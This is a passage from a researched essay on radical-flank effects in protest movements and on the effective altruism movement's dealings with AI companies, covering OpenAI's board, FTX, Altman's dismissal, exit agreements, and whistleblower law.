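| Better farms, less meat | 4.90 | 5.32 |
| No use of animals for food | 5.12 | 5.17 |

Across both agendas, radical tactics by the other group raised support for PACA from 5.01 to 5.25. The other group's agenda had no reliable effect on that support, though people identified somewhat more with PACA when the other group wanted abolition. Radical tactics seemed to help mainly when the demands were modest, but that pattern could be due to chance.

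In their second experiment, 1,656 people read about two climate groups. When the radicals damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars, support for the moderates rose from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale. Willingness to sign the moderates' petition or go to their event rose from 48.9 to 53.1. Support for the moderates did not depend on whether the other group wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year or to phase out their use in cars and heating over fifteen years.

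Simpson and colleagues explain this as a contrast effect. A group that lobbies and marches seems less radical next to people who throw stones, so readers identify with it more and then support it more. But they did not experimentally vary how much readers identified with the moderates, so some readers may have supported the group first and identified with it afterwards.

The benefit was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation in both experiments. Radical tactics reduced support for the other animal group by about 0.95 points, four times PACA's gain, and demanding an end to animal farming reduced it by about 1.9 points. Francione rejects violence and wants abolition, so he belongs in the bottom left cell of the table. On this evidence, a group like his loses a lot of support and neither helps nor hurts the reformers much.

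The design may also favour a positive result, as its authors acknowledge. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which sharpens the contrast. Outside an experiment, people might hear about the radicals months before the moderates and remember only that animal activists throw blood at trucks. The participants also didn't hear an industry spokesman claim that the two groups were the same.

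Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, studied the British campaign group Just Stop Oil. According to *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, the group appeared in March 2022 and announced three years later that it would stop its public actions. Its main demand was a ban on new oil and gas developments in the North Sea. In the week of 7 November 2022, its members climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic. The polling company YouGov had surveyed 1,741 people on 4 November, and it surveyed 1,415 of them again between 14 and 21 November. Between the two surveys, the share who supported Friends of the Earth, a much older and more moderate organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

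The UN's annual climate conference, COP27, ran from 6 to 18 November, so the rise alone is weak evidence of Just Stop Oil's effect. Social Change Lab relied on comparing people by how much their awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown. Those whose awareness had grown most also tended to have warmed most towards Friends of the Earth, but they had not become more supportive of climate policies in general. Social Change Lab argues that news about COP27 would probably have raised support for the policies too.

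This is reasonable, but the measure of awareness is shaky. After the protests, 92% of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. When a reader questioned the figure, one of the researchers replied that around 60% had also claimed to know of organisations the researchers had invented. The reader suspected that some people like to seem well informed about the environment and supportive of environmental charities. If people became keener to give that impression between the two surveys, the same correlation would appear.

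The researchers also found signs of polarisation. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to support climate policies less afterwards if they had identified little with Friends of the Earth at the start, and more if they had identified with it strongly. The researchers called this finding tentative because the pattern was clear when they compared people with each other but statistically weak when they looked at how each person had changed. They found no link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and willingness to donate to Friends of the Earth, sign its petitions or attend its events.

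The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites a larger rise in the same surveys, from 50.4% to 53.7%, and describes it as a rise in support for Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab had reported those numbers as support for the organisation's goals. The fund pays for disruptive protest, so it has an interest in citing the larger rise.

### Attempts to find the effect again

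Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, ran two more experiments. In Britain, 485 people read an invented newspaper article about two student groups that wanted their university to serve greener food. One group, PlanetVeg, demonstrated peacefully in both versions discussed here. SuperGreens collected signatures peacefully in one version, while in the other it harassed people who would not sign and injured a security guard during its demonstration. Support for PlanetVeg averaged 3.36 out of 7 when SuperGreens was peaceful and 4.12 when it was violent. The difference is half a standard deviation, more than three times the effect that Simpson's team had found.

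The American experiment, in which 455 people read about opponents of fracking, had different results. The moderates did not reliably gain support from the contrast with radicals, and the radicals received less support than an equally violent group in a movement where everyone was violent. People who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics, which matters for disputes inside a movement, where the audience is sympathisers.

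In *Replication of The Radical Flank*, Stanford researcher Sebastian Kane (2025) repeated the British experiment with 127 Americans. He found almost no difference in support for PlanetVeg (0.03 of a standard deviation). Participants saw the violent group as more radical, so they had noticed the difference between the articles. He chose a sample large enough for about an 80% chance of detecting an effect as big as the original.

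Kane's result makes an effect of half a standard deviation look unlikely, at least in the United States, but it provides very little evidence about the smaller effect that Simpson's team found. If the true effect is a seventh of a standard deviation, an experiment with 127 people has only about a 12% chance of detecting it, and an 80% chance requires about 1,600 people. Kane also wrote that the original participants lived in the United States, but they were from Britain, so his experiment also tested the effect in a different country.

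A much larger experiment in France is a more serious problem for the theory. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens who read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade or damage to infrastructure. The researchers found no increase in support for a more moderate climate group, although the sample was probably large enough to detect one. The extreme protests also reduced support for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies.

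*They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 people, suggests one reason why results differ. The presence of radicals raised support for a moderate climate group only when the moderates publicly distanced themselves from the radicals' actions, not when they endorsed them. Participants saw the group that distanced itself as less radical and identified with it more. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the moderates in Simpson's experiments said nothing about the radicals and still gained a little support.

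The Austrian result suggests that PauseAI's announcement that it was withdrawing its endorsement of PauseAI US helped PauseAI with any members of the public who noticed. The Austrian experiment is also the only one of these in which one part of a movement publicly criticises another, and the critic gained. But the critics there were moderates rebuking radicals, while Elmore criticises moderates from the radical side.

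The University of Hamburg's *How (radical) protest affects publics* summarises a 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, who concluded that radicals often help moderates and sometimes hurt them, and that harm is more likely when the radicals use violence. In Simpson's experiments, however, moderates gained from comparison with people who threw stones.

The audience's politics may matter too. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. When the press had recently written more about the road-blocking group Last Generation, articles and comments in left-leaning outlets became more favourable to the moderate Fridays for Future, while comments in right-leaning outlets became less favourable. Neither pattern lasted.

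### What extreme protest costs

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), which shares two authors with the 2022 experiments, presents the best-known evidence against extreme protest. Its six experiments covered movements including animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. People supported a movement less when its members blocked highways or vandalised property. In five of the six experiments they also supported its central cause less, largely regardless of their own politics.

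Both sets of results can be true, because a radical group can lose support while a moderate one gains by comparison. They conflict more on whether radical protest reduces support for the cause. Simpson's team found no fall in support for the broader aims of the animal and climate movements, and other researchers have had similar results on climate. Joly found that the public disliked climate blockades but did not significantly change its view of the activists' goals. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Extreme protests made people dislike the protesters in both experiments, and made people more concerned about climate change in the British one. The French experiment suggests the opposite, so radical protest may harm the cause in climate campaigns too.

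### From stones to call-outs

None of these experiments was about AI, and none tested the effect of calling an ally a sellout. The radicals in them attacked meat producers, oil companies and motorists, and did not criticize the moderates. People who read that one group throws stones may think better of a group that does not. But if they read that Elmore considers Anthropic's safety staff sellouts, they may believe the accusation. The contrast would raise support for the staff and the accusation would lower it, and these studies don't show which effect would be stronger.

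PauseAI US is also radical in the way that mattered least. Its demand for a halt to AI development is radical, but it lobbies and marches lawfully. Elmore's language might count as a radical tactic, since *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, which reports three experiments, lists inflammatory rhetoric alongside blocking traffic and damaging property. If it does, the best-supported prediction is that it loses her own organisation some public support, while the benefit to anyone else is much less certain.

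A contrast also works only if people know both groups and can tell them apart. Just Stop Oil was in the news for months. PauseAI US is far less famous, and people who have heard of it may confuse it with PauseAI. If they do, harsh words from one would probably make people think less of both.

Even a clear positive effect would be awkward for Elmore. If she makes Anthropic's safety team look reasonable by comparison, she strengthens the reputation of a company she wants people to leave. The effect would serve her purpose if it instead helped moderate groups that also want a pause but ask for it more gently. People who think the company's safety staff do useful work could welcome the effect in either case.

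The largest gap in the research is how moderates respond to radicals. Social Change Lab asked the public about Friends of the Earth but did not ask whether its staff had become bolder, more cautious or annoyed. Sociologists usually study quarrels within movements separately, as infighting. Ghaziani and Kretschmer (2019) argue in *Infighting and Insurrection* that disagreement can lead to a split but does not have to. In her own work, Kretschmer writes that internal conflict has damaged some movements and advanced others. Neither conclusion helps a campaigner much in deciding whether to publish a particular post.

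A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could give each participant one of three versions of a news story about an AI company's safety team and a group that wants a pause, then measure support for the team, the campaigners and a treaty. The campaigners would ignore the team in the first version, criticise its work in the second, and name its members and call them sellouts in the third. The researchers would need about 2,400 people to detect an effect as small as Simpson's between any two versions. A study closer to Elmore's purpose would recruit computer science students with job offers from AI companies and check a year later where they had gone to work.

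## Effective altruism and AI safety before 2025

In the 2010s, effective altruists offered free careers advice to computer science students who feared AI, and much of it pointed them towards AI companies. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who became the best-known advocate of effective altruism, co-founded the advice charity 80,000 Hours in 2011. It came to recommend research jobs at OpenAI and DeepMind as one way to make AI safer. Supporters of this approach thought that a handful of companies would probably build the most powerful systems, and that engineers there seemed more likely to adopt safety methods from colleagues than from strangers. Few people in the movement expected much from governments, so a public campaign against the companies seemed likely to reduce the movement's influence and achieve nothing.

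80,000 Hours also published doubts about this. In 2022 it asked people in the field whether someone who wants to reduce the danger from AI should take a job that makes AI more capable. The respondents, who were anonymous, disagreed with one another.

### A seat on OpenAI's board

Open Philanthropy, the movement's biggest funder, made the same bet when it granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains the grant, which came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for safety research and work on future policy problems. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from what OpenAI bought with the money. It thought that if very powerful AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI might matter far more than groups that only studied the risks.

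Open Philanthropy at first disagreed with OpenAI about distributing AI widely, but by 2017 it knew of no clear disagreement. One of its sources was a December 2015 essay in which Scott Alexander argued that openness could be dangerous. Emails that OpenAI released in 2024 show that the essay reached the company's founders within about two weeks. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, replied to Elon Musk that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, although sharing everything was good for recruitment in the meantime. The founders therefore considered a friendly critic's argument quickly, but Sutskever may have already held this view, and OpenAI later had commercial reasons for secrecy too.

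The grant also shows how hard it was to get independent advice in such a small field. Open Philanthropy relied heavily on its technical advisers when it identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading organisations, and two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy disclosed this, but OpenAI staff reviewed its page about the grant before publication.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, objected to the grant within weeks. By his count, it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He reasoned that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must be getting something else from the grant, namely the endorsement of people who worried about AI. But the money probably mattered. OpenAI said in 2024 that its non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from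 everyone else, so Open Philanthropy's grant was roughly a fifth of its donations. That weakens Hoffman's argument but strengthens a different complaint, that the movement paid for work it feared.

Defenders of the grant reply that OpenAI would have existed anyway and would have raised money elsewhere. When the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked about the grant in 2023, Karnofsky said the board seat had let Open Philanthropy help with governance at a crucial early time, and acknowledged that some people thought OpenAI had been bad for the world. *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs* quotes the exchange. In 2017, Open Philanthropy had promised to ask whether the partnership produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". Outsiders can hardly check whether it did, because directors seldom reveal what they argued for in board meetings. In early 2018 OpenAI listed Karnofsky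 as one of only four directors, which suggests that he at least had the opportunity to influence its activities.

Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. They disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its direction but said little about this publicly at the time. Amodei has since explained that he thinks it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to carry out your own. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had given money to AI safety for years, led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million.

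OpenAI thus lost many of the people who were most worried about its conduct, much as the Nigerian railway in Hirschman's example lost its most demanding customers. The public learned little from their departure. It also led to another company building frontier models, whose founders hoped that a careful competitor would push the others to be careful. The movement now had friends at two rival companies and kept recommending jobs at both.

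### The warnings about Sam Bankman-Fried

EA leaders were also close to their donors. Sam Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate when MacAskill persuaded him to take a well-paid job in finance and give the money away. In 2017 he co-founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm staffed and initially funded by effective altruists. In 2019 he started an exchange, FTX, and by 2022 he was one of the movement's biggest donors. FTX collapsed that November with more than $8 billion of its customers' money missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

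Some of his early colleagues had tried to remove him in 2018. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* describes a meeting that April at which four Alameda executives offered to buy him out. In a planning document, they accused him of misreporting numbers and keeping poor results from investors, and predicted that he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He refused, and the four resigned, as did about half of the firm's 30 employees.

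According to TIME's sources, Bankman-Fried's co-founder Tara Mac Aulay and others privately took their concerns to MacAskill, to Karnofsky and to Nick Beckstead, who later ran Bankman-Fried's charitable fund. One EA leader wrote in an email that MacAskill had dismissed the worries as "rumor". Naia Bouscal, an Alameda engineer and a close friend of Mac Aulay, said that MacAskill had taken Bankman-Fried's side and "basically threatened Tara" over the phone. Another early employee stayed silent because Bankman-Fried's standing in EA might make it hard to find work there. Mac Aulay had to leave the United States because her visa depended on her job, and she drifted away from the movement.

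None of the people who gave warnings foresaw a fraud on this scale, and prosecutors dated its start to 2019, after most of the warnings. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* (2022) reported part of the story within days of the collapse, but EA leaders said very little for more than a year, on the advice of lawyers.

MacAskill (2024) wrote in *Personal reflections on FTX* that people who left Alameda had told him that Bankman-Fried was reckless and a bad manager, and that the firm would fail. He believed their prediction. When Alameda and FTX then made a fortune, he concluded that they had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured. The investor closest to the dispute had kept some money in the firm. By 2022 several former critics were trading on FTX, advising its fund or accepting its grants, and none of those he was in touch with raised concerns.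 He asked several people who had left Alameda or cut their investment to check this part of his account, and they said it was accurate.

MacAskill did not remember threatening anyone. He contacted the person concerned, who agreed that the conversation had been heated but did not think he had meant to intimidate them.

His explanation is believable, but the early colleagues had claimed both that the firm would fail and that its owner was dishonest. A large profit refuted the first claim but not the second, since a dishonest trader can do very well for a few years. One reader asked MacAskill why the concerns he remembered were all about competence, when TIME's sources had stressed ethics. Another pointed out that former critics had a reason to reconcile with Bankman-Fried because he was funding so much of the movement's work, which made their return poor evidence that he had changed.

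It is also unclear what a listener should have done. A commenter who had reservations about FTX checked their old forecasts and found that in November 2021 they had put the risk of customers losing money at 10% a year, with hacking and bad investments in mind rather than fraud. They told someone about several warning signs, but that person later remembered hardly any of it. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimate in March 2022 was 1.3%.

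MacAskill had options between ignoring the warnings and accusing a donor of a crime. He didn't have to vouch for Bankman-Fried when he texted Elon Musk in 2022, and he could have asked how FTX was run. He now thinks that better sharing of opinions about Bankman-Fried would have helped a little, and that knowing FTX had no working board, risk department or chief financial officer would have helped much more. A worried adviser could have found this out without deciding whose account of 2018 to believe.

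The warnings changed very little. Bankman-Fried left the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2019, about a year after the dispute. MacAskill attributes his departure partly to the former Alameda staff who by then worked at the Centre and were unhappy with Bankman-Fried, and partly to a wider reform of the board. The FTX fund gave more than $160 million to EA causes in less than nine months of 2022, including about $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill.

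Effective Ventures, the parent body of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, made reforms after FTX collapsed. Robinson (2023), in *EV updates*, announced that it had repaid $26.8 million to the FTX estate and tightened its checks on donors, and that it would split into independent organisations. The law firm Mintz had conducted dozens of interviews for Effective Ventures and found no evidence that anyone there knew of the fraud. Halperin (2023), one of the investigators, confirmed this and added that, according to trial testimony, only four people had known. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, was satisfied that the trustees had acted quickly to protect the charity's assets once FTX failed.

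These findings clear EA leaders of an accusation that few of their critics had made. The harder question was how leaders had treated the people who warned them. Effective Ventures did not publish the details of the Mintz investigation, citing confidentiality and legal privilege. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership* argued for a fuller inquiry, although it also called it incredibly unlikely that the leaders knew of the fraud. It reported that one board member, Rebecca Kagan, had resigned because she saw too little reform, while leaders presented the changes to the board as reform. In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, the organisation's leadership later accepted that it had made mistakes that hurt the community.

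### "Democratising Risk"

Eleven months before FTX collapsed, Cremer and Kemp urged the movement to depend less on technology billionaires and to protect whistleblowers. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they criticised the study of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. They argued that its methods were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase the danger. Their main target was what they called the techno-utopian approach, which assumes that humanity can reach its potential only through very advanced technology. They wanted the field to include people with other values and to give the public more say over the risks that experts take on its behalf.

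In a post also titled *Democratising Risk*, Cremer (2021) described what happened when she and Kemp circulated drafts of the paper. More than twenty people reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree, and the published version was the 28th. Many reviewers were generous and improved the paper. Others accused Cremer and Kemp of bad intentions, and some senior scholars tried to stop publication, mostly for fear of offending the movement's funders. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. Several people thanked them privately but asked not to be named.

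Cremer admitted she did not know whether the fear of funders was justified. The funders answered within days. MacAskill wrote that he was sorry and offered to find money for other critics. A grantmaker named Nick promised that such criticism would not count against anyone in his decisions. Another commenter wrote that whoever had warned the authors about angry funders did not speak for Open Philanthropy. The head of EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, said he wanted to pay for critiques.

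Both accounts can be accurate. People who depend on a funder may silence each other without the funder asking for it or knowing about it. A public promise helps, but a researcher whose application fails a year later will never know why. Cremer's post also gives only one side of a private dispute, and the people who tried to stop the paper have not given theirs.

Some readers thought the reviewers had disliked the paper because it was weak. One complained that the paper attempted too much and often asserted its case by citing other work. The reader thought that a field that punishes criticism of its main ideas is in a terrible state, but that funders are entitled to stop supporting people who keep making bad arguments. The reader admitted that this is difficult because believers in an idea have to judge which criticisms of it are bad. Another reader replied that this entitlement gave funders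 dictatorial power over research, which was what Cremer and Kemp had objected to.

The movement readily invited criticism. In 2022 the Centre for Effective Altruism ran a contest with $100,000 in prizes for critiques of EA. But before November 2022 the movement made hardly any of the changes Cremer had asked for in who held power, including smaller funding bodies, open funding decisions and protection for whistleblowers. Effective Ventures' later plan to break itself up resembles her proposals, but Robinson attributed it to the events of 2022.

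### The removal of Sam Altman

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, and Helen Toner joined it a few months later. She had worked at Open Philanthropy and was now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In October 2023 she and two colleagues published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. Their answer was costly signals, which are statements or actions that would hurt the person making them if they turned out to be insincere.

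"Decoding Intentions" spent a few pages comparing OpenAI with Anthropic. It said that the release of ChatGPT appeared to have spurred "frantic corner-cutting" by competitors, and that Anthropic had shown restraint by holding back its own chatbot, Claude. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to criticism that most readers would have called mild. According to *The New York Times*, he told Helen Toner, a co-author and OpenAI board member, that the paper was dangerous for the company while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it, and wrote to colleagues that any criticism from a board member "carries a lot of weight". Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis. She later said that Altman had lied to other directors to try to get her off the board.

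Altman had a point, because a director has duties to the organisation and outsiders will read her criticism as inside information even if it contains none. But OpenAI's board belonged to a non-profit whose stated duty was to humanity, and Toner could reasonably think that an honest comparison of safety practices served that duty. The episode also shows that a polite, careful and accurate critic can still lose the trust of the person she criticises.

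The quarrel was not the main reason for Altman's removal. In 2025, Sutskever testified in a lawsuit that for at least a year he had considered removing Altman. He had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of repeatedly lying and setting executives against one another. Most of its evidence came from another executive, Mira Murati. Toner has given further examples, such as the board learning about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

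On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no examples, even to the staff. By Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Altman was back by Wednesday, and two of the four, Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

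This time nearly everyone except the dissenters threatened to leave. The employees had money at stake because investors were about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Many also trusted Altman, and the board had given them no reason to stop trusting him. McCauley sat on a board of Effective Ventures, so commentators and investors blamed effective altruism, although the directors denied that it had motivated them. Six years after Open Philanthropy bought its board seat, a director from the same circle had used the formal power of such a seat, and the movement had less access to OpenAI than before.

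In March 2024, less than four months after the crisis, a law firm that had reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board found a breakdown of trust. It concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal and that Altman's conduct did not require it. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. It also strengthened its conflict-of-interest rules and set up an anonymous hotline for staff. Altman rejoined the board the same day, in a stronger position than before.

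### The departures of 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and wrote on LessWrong that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it neared AI as capable as people. Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May. Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment safety team with Sutskever, resigned that week and wrote on 17 May that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

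OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. *Fortune* reported that the team never received close to its share. The promise was also smaller than it sounded. *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs* pointed out that the computing used to train leading models was growing by a factor of about 4.2 a year. If OpenAI's total supply grew at that rate, it would be about 311 times as large after four years, and a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 0.1% of the new total.

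Altman answered Leike the same day, agreeing that the company had a lot more to do. Eleven days later OpenAI announced a new board safety committee that included Altman. He left it in September, when OpenAI made it independent of management and gave it power to delay releases. But the company had dissolved the Superalignment team, and the departures continued. Kokotajlo told *Fortune* in August that about 30 people had worked on the long-term dangers of AI at OpenAI and that about 16 remained. In October Miles Brundage, who advised on readiness for very powerful AI, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded his team.

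The exposure of OpenAI's exit agreements had a faster effect. On 17 May, Kelsey Piper of *Vox* reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which also forbade them to mention that it existed. If they refused, they could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo had refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned, and his refusal was therefore a costly signal in the sense used in Toner's paper.

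The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that he had not known about the clause and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". On 22 May Piper published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel shares. By 23 May OpenAI was writing to former employees to release them from the agreements, except where the promise had been mutual, and to assure them they would keep their shares.

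Anthropic had used similar clauses in some severance agreements. After LessWrong users raised the matter that summer, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed this and promised that the company would not enforce the clauses against anyone who raised safety concerns.

OpenAI gave way on the agreements much more quickly than on computing power, probably because the demands were so different. Piper had documents, so nobody could dispute what the clauses contained. The clauses threatened the savings of every employee, including those with no interest in AI safety, and cost OpenAI almost nothing to remove. Computing power for safety research is expensive, the company's products also need it, and outsiders cannot see how much a team receives.

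The release had later effects. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked a court to hear their arguments against OpenAI's plan to end its non-profit's control of the business. Under the old agreements, they might have lost their shares for doing this. About three weeks later, OpenAI dropped that part of the plan. It credited discussions with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had the legal power to object, so the former employees may have made little difference. Kokotajlo then led the writing of *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how AI might escape human control. It brought him far more readers than he had as an employee, though he had no say in what OpenAI did.

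### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, signed anonymously. *A Right to Warn* argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers of AI are not yet illegal.

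The signatories asked companies to accept four principles. Companies would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop criticism over risks. They would set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They would let staff discuss risks openly, as long as staff didn't reveal trade secrets. They would not punish someone who went public after the other channels had failed.

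OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had a hotline. It published its policy on raising concerns that October. None of the companies publicly accepted all four principles that summer. The last was bound to be the hardest to accept, because it would let an employee decide when the company's process had failed. Managers could reasonably worry that an employee with a mistaken fear would publish secrets that helped a competitor or a criminal.

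Legislators took up the idea instead. Toner and William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the letter, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024. That month California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that included whistleblower protections. Senator Charles Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025, but Congress had not passed it by the end of that year.

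Newsom signed a narrower California law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, nearly sixteen months after the letter. Since January 2026, it has barred frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report, and brief their directors every quarter.

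SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate, but the law does not protect them if they post the same warning on LessWrong or give it to a journalist. It also does not cover a product engineer who notices something alarming, although California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. The signatories of the open letter got much of what they wanted on internal and official channels, but very little on public criticism.

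Other causes also contributed. A group of experts Newsom appointed after his veto recommended whistleblower protection in June 2025, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, had already wanted it. But the OpenAI agreements gave supporters an example that needed no technical explanation.

### The movement's own account

While safety staff were leaving OpenAI, others in the AI safety movement were reconsidering its friendly relations with AI companies. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports what 17 specialists said when asked, between March 2023 and February 2024, what mistakes the AI safety community had made. Five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed. All three companies had founders who worried about the dangers of AI. Daniel Filan, an AI researcher, said that if people frightened of climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies,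 "you might think that something was going wrong."

Three of the specialists complained that the movement was too close to the companies. Adam Gleave, who runs a research non-profit, wanted more safety researchers outside industry and more willingness to criticise companies that did too little. Eight thought the movement was too insular, and four thought its members deferred too much to a few leading thinkers. Elmore, one of the 17, condemned the hope of solving the problem through "elite shady back-room deals", by which she meant getting safety-minded people into powerful jobs at the companies.

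Others blamed the critics. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, thought the London company Conjecture had harmed the cause by attacking sensible safety policies for not going far enough. Three people thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake, and one supported it. Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI might have done good overall, because ChatGPT had made politicians pay attention.

The interviewer warned that the sample was not representative. Nobody from MIRI was available, although several people criticised it, and people who did not mention a mistake might still have agreed it was one. Although all 17 already accepted to some degree that AI might cause a catastrophe, none could show whether pressure from inside or outside the companies worked better. Filan noted that environmentalists mostly protest against oil companies while AI safety researchers mostly join AI companies, and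 said it was hard to tell which approach was right.

80,000 Hours changed its practice a little. In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, publicly asked it to stop advertising jobs at OpenAI. The manager of its job board replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety. He said that since the revelations in May, the board had listed OpenAI jobs only in security and direct safety work. He would not remove those because he thought someone could still do good in them.

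## Public attacks on Anthropic and its supporters, 2025 to mid-2026

Holly Elmore tried to win the movement over privately before she attacked anyone by name. She first asked people in effective altruism and the rationalist community why they didn't talk to the public about AI. She told Shapira they answered that the idea sounded too weird and would make the community look bad, so it was better to solve the technical problem themselves. In 2023, when polls suggested that most American adults favoured a six-month pause, she took the idea to Open Philanthropy. She knew from her previous job that people usually started with an informal conversation about a possible new area for grants. Its answers made no sense to her, because Open Philanthropy paid for quick studies of much odder causes.

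Elmore came to believe that Open Philanthropy had turned her down to help Anthropic. The two organisations had close ties, but she has not shown that those ties caused the refusal, and in 2023 a funder could honestly doubt that a campaign for a pause would work. Her attacks can't explain the refusal, because she says her "call-out phase" began about two years later.

In 2024 PauseAI US competed for a share of a donation fund that EA Forum users divided by vote. Elmore spent a long time answering demanding questions, and her organisation ranked high but narrowly missed receiving money. Late in 2025 she told the forum's users that trying to convince them was no longer worth her time. She predicted that they would change their minds when a pause became popular, whatever she said.

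By then Elmore had also fallen out with the rationalists over their response to a book. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. PauseAI US held launch events in about four American cities. Elmore expected LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, to celebrate too, but its users seemed more excited by critiques of the book written in their own style. She concluded that they had never really been trying to save the world.

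As Shapira remembers it, the LessWrong team replied that the book was great but that the site existed to bring out new ideas, not to promote a famous author. Shapira found this sad because MIRI had no other community to turn to. Still, someone can want a book to succeed and think parts of it are weak, and a forum that discouraged critical reviews would catch fewer mistakes. The book became a bestseller anyway. According to Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the book persuaded Greg Casar, a member of Congress, that AI could cause human extinction.

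### Carlsmith's reasons

Joe Carlsmith, whom Elmore called a sellout that November, had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led a team that studied how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He left to help Anthropic write the document describing how its AI model, Claude, should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he argued that such documents would matter more as models became more powerful, and that his background suited him to the work. He also wanted to see firsthand what he had been writing about.

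Carlsmith raised most of the objections himself. Many people who fear AI worry mainly about models that ignore their instructions, and better instructions would do little about that. He gave this some weight, but answered that a model could also cause a catastrophe by following badly chosen instructions, as King Midas got exactly what he asked for.

He thought Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A leading company can publish evidence of danger, do safety research on the most capable models and support regulation, and he thought Anthropic unusually likely to do these things. But he distrusted arguments that relied on Anthropic doing them even if that would cripple its business. He also believed a person could do good inside a company that did harm overall. He agreed with the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the movement's researchers, and said he was adding to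 the problem.

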